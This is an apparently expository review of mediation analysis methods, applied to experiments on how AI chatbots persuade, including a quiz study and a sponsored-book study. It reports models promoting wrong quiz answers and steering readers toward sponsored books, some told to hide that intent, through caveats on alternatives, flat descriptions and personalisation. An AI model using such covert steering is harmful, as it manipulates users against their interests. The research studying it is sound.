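# What makes conversational AI persuasive: mediation analyses and controlled experiments on mechanism

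## What a mediation analysis assumes

An experiment that randomly assigns people to a persuasive conversation or a control group measures how much the conversation changes opinion, but not which part of the conversation caused the change. Mediation analysis tries to identify that part from the same data by splitting the effect into a portion that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and a portion that does not. In research on persuasive AI, the leading candidate for the mediator is the claim count, the number of fact-checkable claims in the conversation. A claim is fact-checkable if someone could check it against evidence, whether it is true or false. The split is easy to calculate, but interpreting it requires an assumption that random assignment does not guarantee.

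### Four effects

The definitions use potential outcomes, which are the values a variable would take for the same person under different conditions. Let T equal 1 for the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control condition. M(1) is the number of claims a person would encounter in the persuasive conversation, and M(0) is the number in the control condition. Y(t, m) is the attitude, on a 0–100 scale, that the person would report under condition t after encountering m claims. E[ ] is the average over the population. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) used this notation in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* to define what a claim about mechanism means.

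| Effect | Definition | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] | How much the conversation changes attitudes, by every route together |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] | Everyone has the persuasive conversation; how much does it matter that they meet its usual number of claims and not the number they would have met in the control condition? |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | Everyone meets only as many claims as in the control condition; how much does the persuasive conversation still change attitudes? |
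| Controlled direct, at m | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | Everyone meets exactly m claims; how much does the persuasive conversation still change attitudes? |

Suppose a participant would encounter 12 claims in the persuasive conversation and 2 in the control condition, and would report an attitude of 54 after the first and 50 after the second. Suppose also that a persuasive conversation with only 2 claims would leave her at 52. The total effect on her attitude is 4 points, of which 2 are indirect (54 − 52) and 2 are direct (52 − 50). Indirect and direct effects defined this way always add up to the total. The total can also be split by measuring the indirect effect in the control condition and the direct effect at 12 claims. Both splits give the same answer unless a claim changes her attitude more in one condition than in the other, which statisticians call an interaction between treatment and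 mediator.

Nobody can observe the 52, because no participant has the persuasive conversation with the claim count of the other condition. In every experiment, each participant has a missing potential outcome, since no one is both treated and untreated. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average of those missing outcomes from the other group, but here no group had the combination that the 52 describes.

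The controlled direct effect is the effect of conversation when the claim count is fixed at the same number, m, for everybody. A researcher could run that experiment. However, the effect varies with m if claims and conversation interact, and subtracting it from the total effect does not in general give the indirect effect.

### The linear model

Most applied work estimates the split with two regressions. Leaving out intercepts and background covariates, they are

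M = aT + e₁

Y = c′T + bM + e₂

The coefficient a is the number of claims that the conversation adds, and b is the change in attitude that goes with one more claim among people in the same condition. The direct effect, c′, is the effect of the conversation that remains when the regression holds the number of claims constant. The indirect effect is ab, and the total effect is c′ + ab.

The product of two estimates does not follow a bell curve unless the sample is large, so researchers usually compute a confidence interval for it by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their participants, with replacement, fit both regressions again and multiply the new a by the new b. They repeat this a thousand or more times, and the middle 95% of the products form the interval. The interval reflects only sampling error, so if b is biased, adding participants will produce a narrower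 interval around the wrong number.

The product of coefficients also fails when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone signs a petition, and the analyst models it with a curve such as probit or logit. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay in which a negative news story about a Latino immigrant made readers more anxious and more opposed to immigration. For one outcome, the preference for less immigration, the product was 0.347, while the total effect on the probability of that answer was 0.195. Read as a probability, the product would make the effect through anxiety larger than the total effect. Imai and colleagues instead fit the two models, predict each person's mediator with and without the treatment, enter both predictions into the outcome model with the treatment held fixed, and average the difference. This method estimated the effect through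 anxiety at 0.105.

### Why random assignment does not reach the mediator

What would make ab equal the natural indirect effect? Imai and colleagues give a sufficient condition that they call sequential ignorability, in two steps:

{Y(t′, m), M(t)} is independent of T, given X

Y(t′, m) is independent of M(t), given T = t and X

X stands for characteristics the researchers measured before treatment. The first line holds by design because a computer assigned people to conversations at random. The second line requires that, among people in the same condition with the same X, the number of claims each person encountered is independent of how they would respond to any given number of claims. No experimental procedure ensures this, and it cannot be refuted with data. The linear model also assumes that claims and conversation do not interact.

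The second line is hard to believe in a live conversation, because the person helps determine how many claims the AI makes. Someone talkative asks follow-up questions and draws out more evidence. Someone receptive stays longer and so hears more claims, but would have been easier to persuade even with half as many. Persuasion may also lead to more claims. If someone's attitude begins to shift in the second exchange, that shift may lead her to ask for more detail in the third. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this kind of reverse causality among the well-known problems with mediation analyses.

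A worked example shows the size of the problem. Suppose the persuasive conversation adds 10 claims, each claim truly adds 0.1 percentage points (pp, which on an attitude scale means points out of 100), and the conversation adds another 1 pp directly. The true indirect effect is 10 × 0.1 = 1 pp and the total is 2 pp, so claims carry half of it. Now add a trait U that nobody measured, call it openness, with a variance of 1. Each unit of U adds 5 claims to a person's conversation and, separately, 1 pp to her attitude. The variance in claims from all other sources is 25. Then

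M = 10T + 5U + e₁

Y = 1T + 0.1M + 1U + e₂

Randomisation has done its work: U has the same average in both groups. The first regression recovers the 10 claims correctly, and a comparison of group means recovers the total of 2 pp. The error enters through b. Within a group, the variance in claims is 5² × 1 + 25 = 50, and the covariance between claims and U is 5. A person with one claim more than her group's average therefore has, on average, 5/50 = 0.1 units more U, and that is worth 0.1 pp. The regression cannot see U, so it adds this to the real effect of the claim:

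estimated b = 0.1 + 5/50 = 0.2

| | Truth | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per claim | 0.1 pp | 0.2 pp |
| Indirect effect | 1 pp | 2 pp |
| Direct effect | 1 pp | 0 pp |
| Total effect | 2 pp | 2 pp |
| Proportion mediated | 50% | 100% |

A half-mediated effect looks fully mediated. The error can't be detected from the output, because the estimated total effect is correct and the model fits well.

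In many persuasion studies, the control group has no conversation about the issue, so everyone in it has a claim count of zero. The estimate of b then comes entirely from comparing treated people whose conversations contained many claims with treated people whose conversations contained few. This comparison is observational, and the experiment's randomisation does not protect it from confounding. If hardly anyone in the treated group met close to zero claims, the direct effect is also an extrapolation, since it describes a kind of persuasive conversation that almost nobody had.

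### Rival features and noisy measures

The confounder can be another feature of the conversation as well as a trait that people bring to it. A persuasive AI that makes more claims may also write longer messages, sound more confident and build more rapport. Data Colada calls it very likely that the mediators a study leaves out correlate with the one it includes.

Suppose that claims have no effect on attitudes. The conversation adds 10 claims and raises rapport by 2 points, and each point of rapport moves attitudes by 1 pp, so the total effect is again 2 pp. Within each group, claims have a standard deviation of 5, rapport has a standard deviation of 2, and the two correlate at 0.5. An analyst who measures only claims will find that each additional claim is associated with 0.2 pp of attitude change. Multiplying this by the 10 added claims gives 2 pp, so claims will wrongly appear to mediate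 the whole effect.

Putting both features into the regression solves the problem in this case, provided that the analyst measures both well. If half of the variance in the rapport score is noise, which is plausible for a short questionnaire, the joint regression assigns about 1.1 pp to claims and 0.9 pp to rapport. More than half of the effect still goes to claims, the inert feature, because the claim count is less noisy and acts as a proxy for the part of rapport that the questionnaire missed. Comparisons between mediators therefore tend to favour whichever one the researchers could measure more precisely.

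With a single mediator and no confounding, random measurement error has the opposite effect, shrinking b towards zero. It leaves a intact because the errors average out across a group. If the first example had no U, a claim counter whose errors varied as much as the true counts would halve b from 0.1 to 0.05, giving an indirect effect of 0.5 pp and a direct effect of 1.5 pp. With U, the same noise reduces b from 0.2 to 0.1, which is correct only because the two errors cancel, and no one could tell this from the estimate. When errors are not random, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. For example, if a counter finds more claims in longer messages regardless of their content, the estimated effect of claim count will include part of any effect of length.

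A deeper difficulty arises when one feature causes another. Longer messages leave room for more claims, and length may also persuade in its own right, perhaps by suggesting effort. Length then confounds the link between claims and attitudes, and the treatment itself changes length. Imai and colleagues show that sequential ignorability fails in this case even if length is measured perfectly, because the covariates X may include only pre-treatment characteristics. Controlling for length can still show the effect of a claim at a given length, but estimating the natural indirect effect requires further assumptions, such as no interaction between conversation and claims.

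These problems all affect the most quotable result of a mediation analysis, the "proportion mediated", which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the immigration experiment it was 0.105/0.195, or about 54%. This figure is less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the direct effect ran from −0.021 to 0.209, so the data were compatible with no direct effect and with one about as large as the total effect. The ratio is unstable when the total effect is small, as it often is in persuasion research, and it can exceed 100% if the direct effect is negative. Proportions from separate analyses of overlapping mediators can also add up to more than 100%.

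### The methodological dispute

Such objections have had little influence on practice. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, observe that nearly every issue of a leading journal in social or personality psychology contains an analysis that regresses outcomes on treatments and measured mediators, though statisticians have criticised the method for decades. Stuart, Schmid and colleagues (2021) reached the conclusion in their title, *Assumptions Not Often Assessed or Satisfied in Published Mediation Analyses*, after reviewing published work in psychology and psychiatry.

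Researchers can also experiment on the mediator. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) called this a step in the right direction but argued that it does not go far enough, because some threats to inference arise chiefly in the study of mediators and persist even in experiments. In AI conversation, an instruction that raises the number of claims may also make messages longer. It may change the number of claims for only some people, and the experiment is then informative only about those people. People also differ in how they respond to claims, and these differences matter more than one might expect.

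Consider the strategy of running two experiments, one to show that the treatment raises the mediator and another to show that the mediator raises the outcome. The conclusion that the treatment works through the mediator seems to follow. Imai and colleagues built a small population in which it is false. Put into the terms of AI persuasion, with a claim count that is either high or low and an opinion that is either for or against, it has four kinds of people:

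- For 30%, the conversation raises the claim count from low to high, and a high count turns them against the proposal.
- For another 30%, the claim count is low whatever happens, though a high one would have won them over.
- For 10%, the conversation lowers the claim count, and since a high count would have put them off, this wins them over.
- For the last 30%, the claim count is high whatever happens, and a high count wins them over.

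On average, the conversation raises the share of people with a high claim count by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a high claim count raises support by 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both experiments would therefore give positive results. But the conversation changes the claim count only in the first group, who get more claims and turn away, and the third, who get fewer and come round, so the indirect effect is −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2. Showing only that the treatment changes the mediator is weaker still, because it provides no evidence that the mediator changes the outcome.

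Imai, Keele, Tingley and Yamamoto accept nearly all of this, but they argue that the study of mechanisms is "too important to abandon" and that the analyst should report how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Their sensitivity analysis uses ρ, the correlation between the two error terms e₁ and e₂. ρ is zero if sequential ignorability holds, and an unmeasured trait that raises both claims and agreement makes it positive. The analyst recomputes the indirect effect at different values of ρ and notes where it reaches zero. In the immigration experiment, the effect reached zero at ρ = 0.43, and its 95% interval included zero once ρ passed 0.34. For the effect to be zero, an unmeasured disposition to fear would have had to explain about 26% of the variance in both anxiety and opinion.

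Two indirect effects of the same size can differ a good deal in how far ρ must be from zero to eliminate them. Imai and colleagues studied how much Republican incumbents in American congressional elections gain from scaring off strong challengers, and found nearly identical indirect effects of 1.25 points of vote share in 1976 and 1.27 in 1980. The 1976 effect would fall to zero at a ρ of −0.39, and the 1980 effect at −0.20.

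The worked example does badly on this test. Suppose that attitudes within each group have a standard deviation of about 20 points. The trait U then accounts for half of the variance in claims but only a quarter of one per cent of the variance in attitudes, and it produces a ρ of roughly 0.035. That was enough to double the indirect effect, and a ρ of about 0.07 would reduce the estimate of 2 pp to zero. If adjusting for people's attitudes before the conversation halved the spread in attitudes, this threshold would rise to about 0.14. But when persuasive effects are only a few points on a noisy scale, a confounder that explains almost none of the variance in attitudes can still produce a bias as large as the effect under study.

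Sensitivity analysis also has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. This version covers only confounders that exist before the treatment. Rival explanations such as message length, which the treatment changes, require a separate method. The analysis also doesn't supply a value of ρ at which a reader should stop believing the result. It lets researchers examine how false the assumption could be, which is more useful than asking whether it is true, but they still have to make judgements about traits no one measured.

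### Designs that manipulate the mediator

The two camps disagree least about research design. In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) showed that an ordinary experiment cannot establish even the sign of the indirect effect if one assumes only that the treatment was random. They derived the range of indirect effects compatible with the data for a yes-or-no mediator and outcome, and found that it always includes zero. They then compared designs in which the researcher also acts on the mediator. The last row of the table adds another design, which political scientists use in survey experiments.

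| Design | What the researcher does | What it identifies | Assumptions beyond randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | Randomises the conversation and measures claims | Total effect; natural indirect effect only with the added assumption | Sequential ignorability |
| Parallel | Randomises the conversation in one half of the sample, and both conversation and claim count in the other | Controlled direct effects; natural indirect effect with the added assumption | Setting the claim count has no side effects; no interaction for any individual |
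| Crossover | Gives each person both conditions in turn, holding the claim count in the second at its value from the first | Natural direct and indirect effects | No side effects; nothing carries over from the first condition |
| Parallel encouragement | Randomises the conversation and a nudge towards more or fewer claims | A range for the indirect effect among people who respond to the nudge; a single value in a linear model | The nudge works only through claims and never backfires |
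| Total effect against controlled direct effect | Randomises the conversation, and whether the claim count runs free or stays fixed | The part of the effect that disappears when claims are fixed | Fixing the claim count has no side effects |

Although the parallel design randomises everything, it does not let the analyst observe a persuasive conversation with the claim count that the same person would have had in the control condition. The analyst therefore estimates the direct effect at each claim count in the second half of the sample, averages these estimates, and subtracts the average from the total effect in the first half. This assumes that, for each person, a claim has the same effect with and without the persuasive conversation. Equal effects on average are not enough. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto describe a population in which the differences average out to zero, yet the formula gives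 an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1. They also point to a case in which the assumption seems to fail. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a region of the brain while people decided whether to accept a share of some money, and the pulses made less difference when the offer was fair than when it was unfair. Without the assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect, though that range sometimes excludes zero.

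The crossover design comes closest to observing the missing outcome. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto illustrate it with job discrimination. A researcher could send out the real résumés of black applicants, then send them out again under white-sounding names, changing only the names. The qualifications stay at their natural value while the apparent race changes. The two versions can go to different employers, so the first doesn't influence the response to the second. Persuasion experiments cannot avoid that risk in the same way, because the mediator arises within each participant's own conversation, and someone who has changed her mind about a policy cannot then go through the control condition as she was before.

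Encouragement designs suit mediators that researchers can influence but not set directly. For the immigration experiment, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto suggest asking a random subset of participants to write about an event that made them anxious. They warn that participants may take the task as a hint that the study is about the bad side of immigration, which could change their answers by a route other than anxiety. This would violate what economists call the exclusion restriction. They also warn that writing may calm some people instead of making them more anxious. Instructing an AI to use more facts is also an encouragement in this sense.

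Bullock and Green favour implicit-mediation analysis, in which the researcher runs several versions of the treatment. According to Data Colada's summary, these versions should differ in how strongly they engage the mediator. The approach replaces inference from a single treatment and a measured mediator.

The last design in the table asks for less and assumes less. One part of the sample has the persuasive or the control conversation with claims running free, which gives the total effect. Another part has the same two conditions with the claim count held at m, which gives the controlled direct effect at m. The difference between the two is the eliminated effect, and by the definitions above it is the sum of two things:

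total effect − controlled direct effect at m = natural indirect effect + (natural direct effect − controlled direct effect at m)

The term in brackets measures interaction, which is how far the direct effect at people's ordinary claim counts differs from the direct effect at m. The design usually cannot separate the two components. A large eliminated effect shows that claims help explain the persuasion, either because they transmit it or because the rest of the conversation is more persuasive when they are present. That is enough for many purposes, particularly predicting what would happen if the claims were removed.

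The two components can be separated when people in the control condition meet no claims about the issue and the researcher fixes the claim count at zero. Then M(0) and m are equal for everyone, the term in brackets is zero, and the eliminated effect equals the natural indirect effect. The researcher can now observe the outcome of a persuasive conversation without claims, which an ordinary experiment cannot show. In the worked example, that conversation would yield 1 pp, compared with 2 pp when the number of claims is not fixed. The unmeasured trait U would not bias this comparison, because the researcher rather than the participant determined the number of claims.

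This design depends on removing the factual claims without changing anything else. A message without them may also be shorter, vaguer or odder, and then the loss of persuasion is not due to the missing claims alone. If some claims remain, the design will usually understate their effect, because both conditions contain claims. A small difference between the conditions can therefore mean either that claims matter little or that the researcher didn't remove enough of them, and only a count of the remaining claims can show which.

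## Mediation models fitted to conversation transcripts

A team that has the transcripts of a persuasion experiment can count features of the text and fit a mediation model without running a second experiment. Two teams did this with conversations in which an AI tried to steer a choice. One team's results suggest that confident wording is the mediator, while the other's suggest that it is lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives. In both studies, though, the largest single path is through text length. Neither team included the number of factual claims in its models, so length may be a proxy for it.

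### The quiz experiment

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. The study recruited 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. A computer assigned 180 of them to work alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude or another participant, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to promote either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

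The outcome is compliance, the percentage of questions on which the quiz taker chose the promoted answer.

| Promoted answer | Claude | Human | Difference [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp [4.7, 10.6] |
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp [0.8, 6.1] |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp [5.9, 14.8] |

Compliance overstates persuasion towards correct answers, because people who worked alone already answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Compared with that group, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it promoted correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it promoted incorrect ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

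The mediation models exclude the people who worked alone and compare conversations with Claude (T = 1) to conversations with a human (T = 0). The effect to be explained is Claude's lead of about 8 points. A feature that Claude and the humans used equally could be responsible for most of the persuasion in both groups and still show no mediation effect.

### Five candidate mediators

Liu and colleagues measured five features of each persuader's text: word count, emotional tone, and the density of hedges, boosters and maximisers. Hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" signal caution, boosters such as "deeply" signal a high degree, and maximisers such as "completely" and "totally" signal the extreme of a scale. The team fitted one model for each feature and then a model with all five.

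In the word-count model, Claude wrote 622 more words per quiz taker than the humans did (a). Among people with the same kind of persuader, each additional word was associated with 0.011 pp more compliance (b). The estimated effect through length is the product of the unrounded values, 6.54 pp, which is most of Claude's lead. A test that assumes the product follows a bell curve gives p = 0.037, while the bootstrap interval just includes zero. Both results are weak evidence, and length could explain anything from none of the lead to more than all of it.

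| Feature | Claude minus human (a) | Indirect effect, one mediator (pp) | Indirect effect, all five (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +622 | 6.54 [−0.02, 12.20] | 4.84 [−1.42, 10.89] |
| Maximisers | +0.15 | 1.53 [0.77, 2.77] | 1.41 [0.72, 2.69] |
| Boosters | −0.46 | 0.05 [−0.77, 0.94] | 0.30 (p = 0.48) |
| Hedges | −0.60 | −0.41 [−1.19, 0.32] | −0.18 (p = 0.68) |
| Emotional tone | −0.02 | −0.15 [−0.52, 0.11] | −0.17 (p = 0.30) |
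| Total | | | 6.20 [−0.20, 12.43] |

Maximiser density is the only feature whose path stays distinguishable from zero in the joint model. Based on this result, Liu and colleagues hypothesised, while being explicitly cautious, that Claude persuaded better partly because it expressed extreme confidence. This can be called the conviction hypothesis. It is plausible given older research on human communication, which found that listeners tend to treat confident speakers as knowledgeable.

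But the path that passes the test is small. It accounts for 1.41 of the 7.93 points, or 18% of the lead, while the estimate for length is more than three times as large. Length fails the test because its estimate is so imprecise. The standard error of b for words is 0.005, which becomes about 3 pp when multiplied by the difference of 622 words. The published standard errors also imply that word counts within a group had a standard deviation of only about 160 words. Claude and the humans were therefore almost four standard deviations apart, and hardly any human wrote as much as a typical Claude conversation contained. The model has to extrapolate the effect of length across a range that includes almost no conversations. For maximisers the gap was only about half a standard deviation, which makes a small path much easier to detect.

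The direct effect in the joint model is 1.73 pp with a standard error of 3.57, so it could plausibly lie between −5 and 9 pp. This estimate is too imprecise to establish full mediation.

The other two markers, hedges and boosters, provide little support for the conviction hypothesis. If confidence persuades, hedges should lower compliance and boosters should raise it. Within each group, neither was detectably related to compliance, and both estimates were slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Claude also used fewer boosters than the humans. The evidence for conviction therefore comes only from maximisers, one of the three word lists. Liu and colleagues note that they counted these words without regard to context and that maximisers may be a proxy for something else in the text.

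### Confounding in the quiz models

The experiment randomly assigned who talked to Claude, so the differences in the second column of the table are causal. The link from maximisers to compliance comes from comparing people within a group, so interpreting it as causal requires sequential ignorability. In a rough version of Imai and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, based on the published coefficients, the maximiser path would fall to zero at a ρ of about 0.15 and the word-count path at about 0.08. Both values are far below the threshold in the immigration experiment.

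One possible such confounder is whether the promoted answer is correct. A persuader may write "definitely" more readily about a correct answer, and quiz takers accept correct answers far more often whatever the wording. Chance determined whether the persuader promoted a correct or incorrect answer on each question, so some people received seven correct promotions out of ten and others three. That variation alone would spread compliance by about 7 points, roughly an eighth of its variance. If the mix of correct and incorrect promotions also explained about a sixth of the variance in maximiser use, it could produce the entire maximiser path unless the model adjusts for it.

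A quiz taker who pushes back may also cause the persuader to use more cautious language.

The linear model also assumes that a maximiser has the same effect whoever writes it, but results from Liu and colleagues make this doubtful. On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with the humans, and it fell by about one point with each further question. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference (59.1% and 60.0%). If confident wording becomes less persuasive once the listener has noticed a confident error, its effect differs between Claude and the human persuaders, and a single b cannot describe both.

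### Offsetting effects with DeepSeek

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3. They assigned two thirds of the new quiz takers to DeepSeek and one third to work alone. Compared with the solo group, DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points when it promoted correct answers and lowered it by 17.5 percentage points when it promoted incorrect ones.

The follow-up had no human persuaders for lack of time, so the team compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study, using only the trivia and illusion questions that both studies included. Average compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). DeepSeek clearly outperformed humans only when promoting wrong answers, with 34.7% compliance against 28.2%.

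In the five-mediator model, this near-tie was the sum of two opposing effects, a pattern statisticians call suppression. The indirect effect through the five features was +3.24 pp, including 1.61 through maximisers and 0.96 through boosters, and the direct effect was −4.58 pp. DeepSeek's text contained more of the features that go with compliance, so the model predicts from those features alone that it should have beaten the humans by about 3 points. The direct effect is the shortfall from that prediction, which the regression attributes to everything about DeepSeek that the five features leave out.

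A total effect of zero doesn't show that no mechanism is at work, because opposing effects can cancel out, which is called suppression. For example, an AI could gain persuasiveness from confident wording and lose as much by being tedious. The researchers had another AI count repetitive phrasing and rhetorical devices, and it found an average of 3.1 per conversation for humans, 5.3 for Claude and 5.7 for DeepSeek. Repetition might explain some of the negative direct effect, although Claude was nearly as repetitive as DeepSeek and still beat the humans.

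The apparent suppression here, however, may come from the comparison. The mediation model estimates a total effect of −0.75 pp, but the two averages differ by +3.2 pp. If the total effect were +3.2 pp, subtracting the same indirect effect would leave a direct effect of about zero, so there would be no suppression.

Participants were also not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or human persuaders. The two groups signed up for different studies, and the rest of their quizzes contained different questions. The direct effect therefore includes any difference between the samples in knowledge or suspicion, which is why Liu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They count the maximiser path as a replication of the Claude result, but both analyses use the same human persuaders, so the second is only partly a new test. DeepSeek also used maximisers more often than Claude but had a smaller advantage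 over the humans, so confident wording is evidently not enough to make one model more persuasive than another.

### Steering the choice of a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice with no correct answer. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. In the chat conditions, participants talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

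| Condition | What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A search engine with sponsored titles at the top | 22.4% [18.3, 26.5] |
| Placement | A chatbot that listed sponsored titles first and described all titles neutrally | 26.8% [22.5, 31.2] |
| Persuasion | The same chatbot with an instruction to promote sponsored titles | 61.2% [56.4, 65.9] |
| Labelled | Persuasion with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% [50.6, 60.4] |
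| Concealed | Persuasion with an instruction to hide the intent | 40.7% [35.9, 45.5] |

The first three rows come from one randomised experiment. Moving from search to chat added 4 pp, which could be chance, and the instruction to persuade added another 34 pp.

The mediation analysis does not explain that jump because Salvi and colleagues fitted it only to the last three conditions, about 1,200 conversations. It addresses why concealment and labelling changed the result when persuasion was already under way.

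Two of the researchers read a sample of conversations and agreed on eleven strategies. Six promote a book, for example by tying it to the participant's stated tastes, and five disparage one, for example by attaching caveats. Three AI models then coded every description, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. For each strategy in each conversation, the researchers subtracted the strategy's frequency in descriptions of other books from its frequency in descriptions of sponsored books, and reversed the sign for the five disparaging strategies. The indirect effect is the sum of eleven products ab, one for each strategy.

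Three strategies were clearly associated with a higher chance of a sponsored choice. The chance was 20.9 pp [10.9, 31.0] higher with full use of caveats against the alternatives than with equal treatment. Flat, perfunctory descriptions of the alternatives were associated with an increase of 18.9 pp [7.7, 30.0], and personalisation with an increase of 11.8 pp [3.8, 19.8].

Concealment narrowed the gap between sponsored and other books on all three strategies, from 65 to 33 pp for personalisation, from 55 to 38 pp for caveats, and from 42 to 8 pp for flat descriptions. Multiplying these changes by the coefficients attributes roughly 4, 4 and 6 pp of the lost persuasion to them, respectively, while the other eight strategies offset about 2 pp. The largest estimated contribution comes from flat descriptions, the strategy on which human coders agreed least.

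The researchers used scores from LIWC-22 as a second set of mediators. This program measures a text's length and the share of its words that appear in certain lists. The next table shows how much of each difference from the persuasion condition the two sets account for.

| Difference from persuasion | Mediators | Total (pp) | Direct (pp) | Indirect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Eleven strategies | −5.7 [−12.6, 1.1] | about −6 [−14.8, 2.4] | 0.6 [−5.0, 5.7] |
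| Labelled | Word-list measures | −5.7 [−12.6, 1.1] | −4.7 [−11.5, 2.2] | −0.9 [−2.5, 0.5] |
| Concealed | Eleven strategies | −20.5 [−27.3, −13.8] | −8.8 [−17.9, 0.2] | −11.8 [−17.7, −5.5] |
| Concealed | Word-list measures | −20.5 [−27.3, −13.8] | −5.1 [−15.8, 5.7] | −15.4 [−23.6, −7.4] |
| Concealed | Both sets | −20.5 [−27.3, −13.8] | −1.5 [−12.7, 9.6] | −18.9 [−27.7, −10.5] |

For concealment, the strategies account for 57% of the difference [26%, 103%] and the word-list measures for about 75% [35%, 137%]. The two sets overlap. The chatbot's word count alone accounts for 11.4 pp, and as Salvi and colleagues note, a chatbot that describes rival books perfunctorily also writes less about them. With both sets in one model, the features account for over 90% of the difference, but no single feature remains significant after correction for multiple testing. Together, the measured features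 track how concealment changed the text, but the effect can't be divided among them with these data.

The label's total effect may be zero, which leaves little to divide between the strategies and other causes, and the bootstrap interval for the share that the strategies account for is nearly 600 percentage points wide. The more useful result is that the label barely changed how the models wrote, so any effect it had would have come from how participants read the same kind of text.

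The analysis also cannot measure the effect of a strategy that appears in every conversation. The models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, which left almost no variation to compare. This strategy had no significant association with choice, but it could still be a large part of why 61% of participants chose sponsored books, compared with 27% without persuasion.

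Sequential ignorability is at least as hard to accept here as in the quiz. Sponsored books were chosen at random, so some participants were offered a sponsored book that suited them and four alternatives that did not. A chatbot can easily personalise its praise for a book that fits the request, and can reasonably add caveats about books that don't. The participant would probably have preferred the better match anyway, so fit would raise both the strategy scores and the rate of sponsored choices. Participants' preferences can also affect the chatbot's behaviour, because someone who warms to a sponsored book asks about it and the chatbot then writes more. Salvi and colleagues accept that something about a conversation could have produced both the strategies and the susceptibility, and they call their coefficients partial associations.

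They describe the other step, from condition to strategy, as causal because of randomisation. This claim is weaker than it appears because persuasion and concealment were tested in separate studies. The persuasion condition ran from 19 to 26 January 2026 in the first study, and the labelled and concealed conditions ran from 9 to 11 February in the second. Recruitment and procedure were the same, so the risk is smaller than in the DeepSeek comparison.

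Two of the word-list measures, clout and certitude, bear on the conviction hypothesis. Clout scores the confidence and status that language conveys. It was clearly associated with sponsored choices, and its fall under concealment would account for about 4 of the 20.5 percentage points. Certitude measures the share of words that express certainty, so it is closer to a count of maximisers. Its association with choice was not distinguishable from zero.

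### A later test of the conviction hypothesis

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the hypothesis in a contest over British policy proposals, in which several AI models were more persuasive than humans ranging from lay people to champion debaters. The AI used fewer maximisers and boosters than the humans, but also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three markers did not reduce its advantage.

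This negative finding needs weaker assumptions than the positive one from the quiz. The AI used fewer maximisers, so a is negative. If maximisers persuade, using fewer of them should have reduced the AI's lead, and adjusting for them should make the lead larger. They could explain the lead only if they made messages less persuasive. Listeners were randomly assigned to persuaders, so no confounder within the groups can reverse the sign of a. The argument still assumes that a and b are similar across people, and it does not cover hedges, which the AI avoided, as the conviction hypothesis would predict. For hedges, the only evidence is the regression adjustment, which has the usual weakness in estimating b.

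Statistical method is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Both teams counted words and adjusted for them in a regression, and confounding could have distorted either estimate of b. But the studies already differ on which side used more maximisers, which is only a comparison of groups. Measurement might contribute a little, because human persuaders in the quiz wrote an average of 14 words per question, so a single "definitely" could make up 7% of what they wrote for a question.

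The choice of models and opponents is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek and Claude differed in their use of maximisers even on the same kind of quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues used other models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and gave them an information prompt, an instruction to persuade by presenting facts and evidence, which may have led them to use fewer intensifiers. The human opponents also changed, from participants who typed a line or two to a group that included trained debaters.

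The task could change b, the effect of a maximiser on the listener. A quiz question has a right answer that the partner might know, so a listener with no view of her own can reasonably treat confidence as a clue. On a policy question she usually has an opinion already, and her partner's certainty is less informative. An experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) complicates this explanation. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better, so this task also had a right answer. An AI chatbot raised correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered them by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Paid human advisers had significantly less influence. The transcripts tentatively suggested that the AI's advantage came from more persuasive argumentation.

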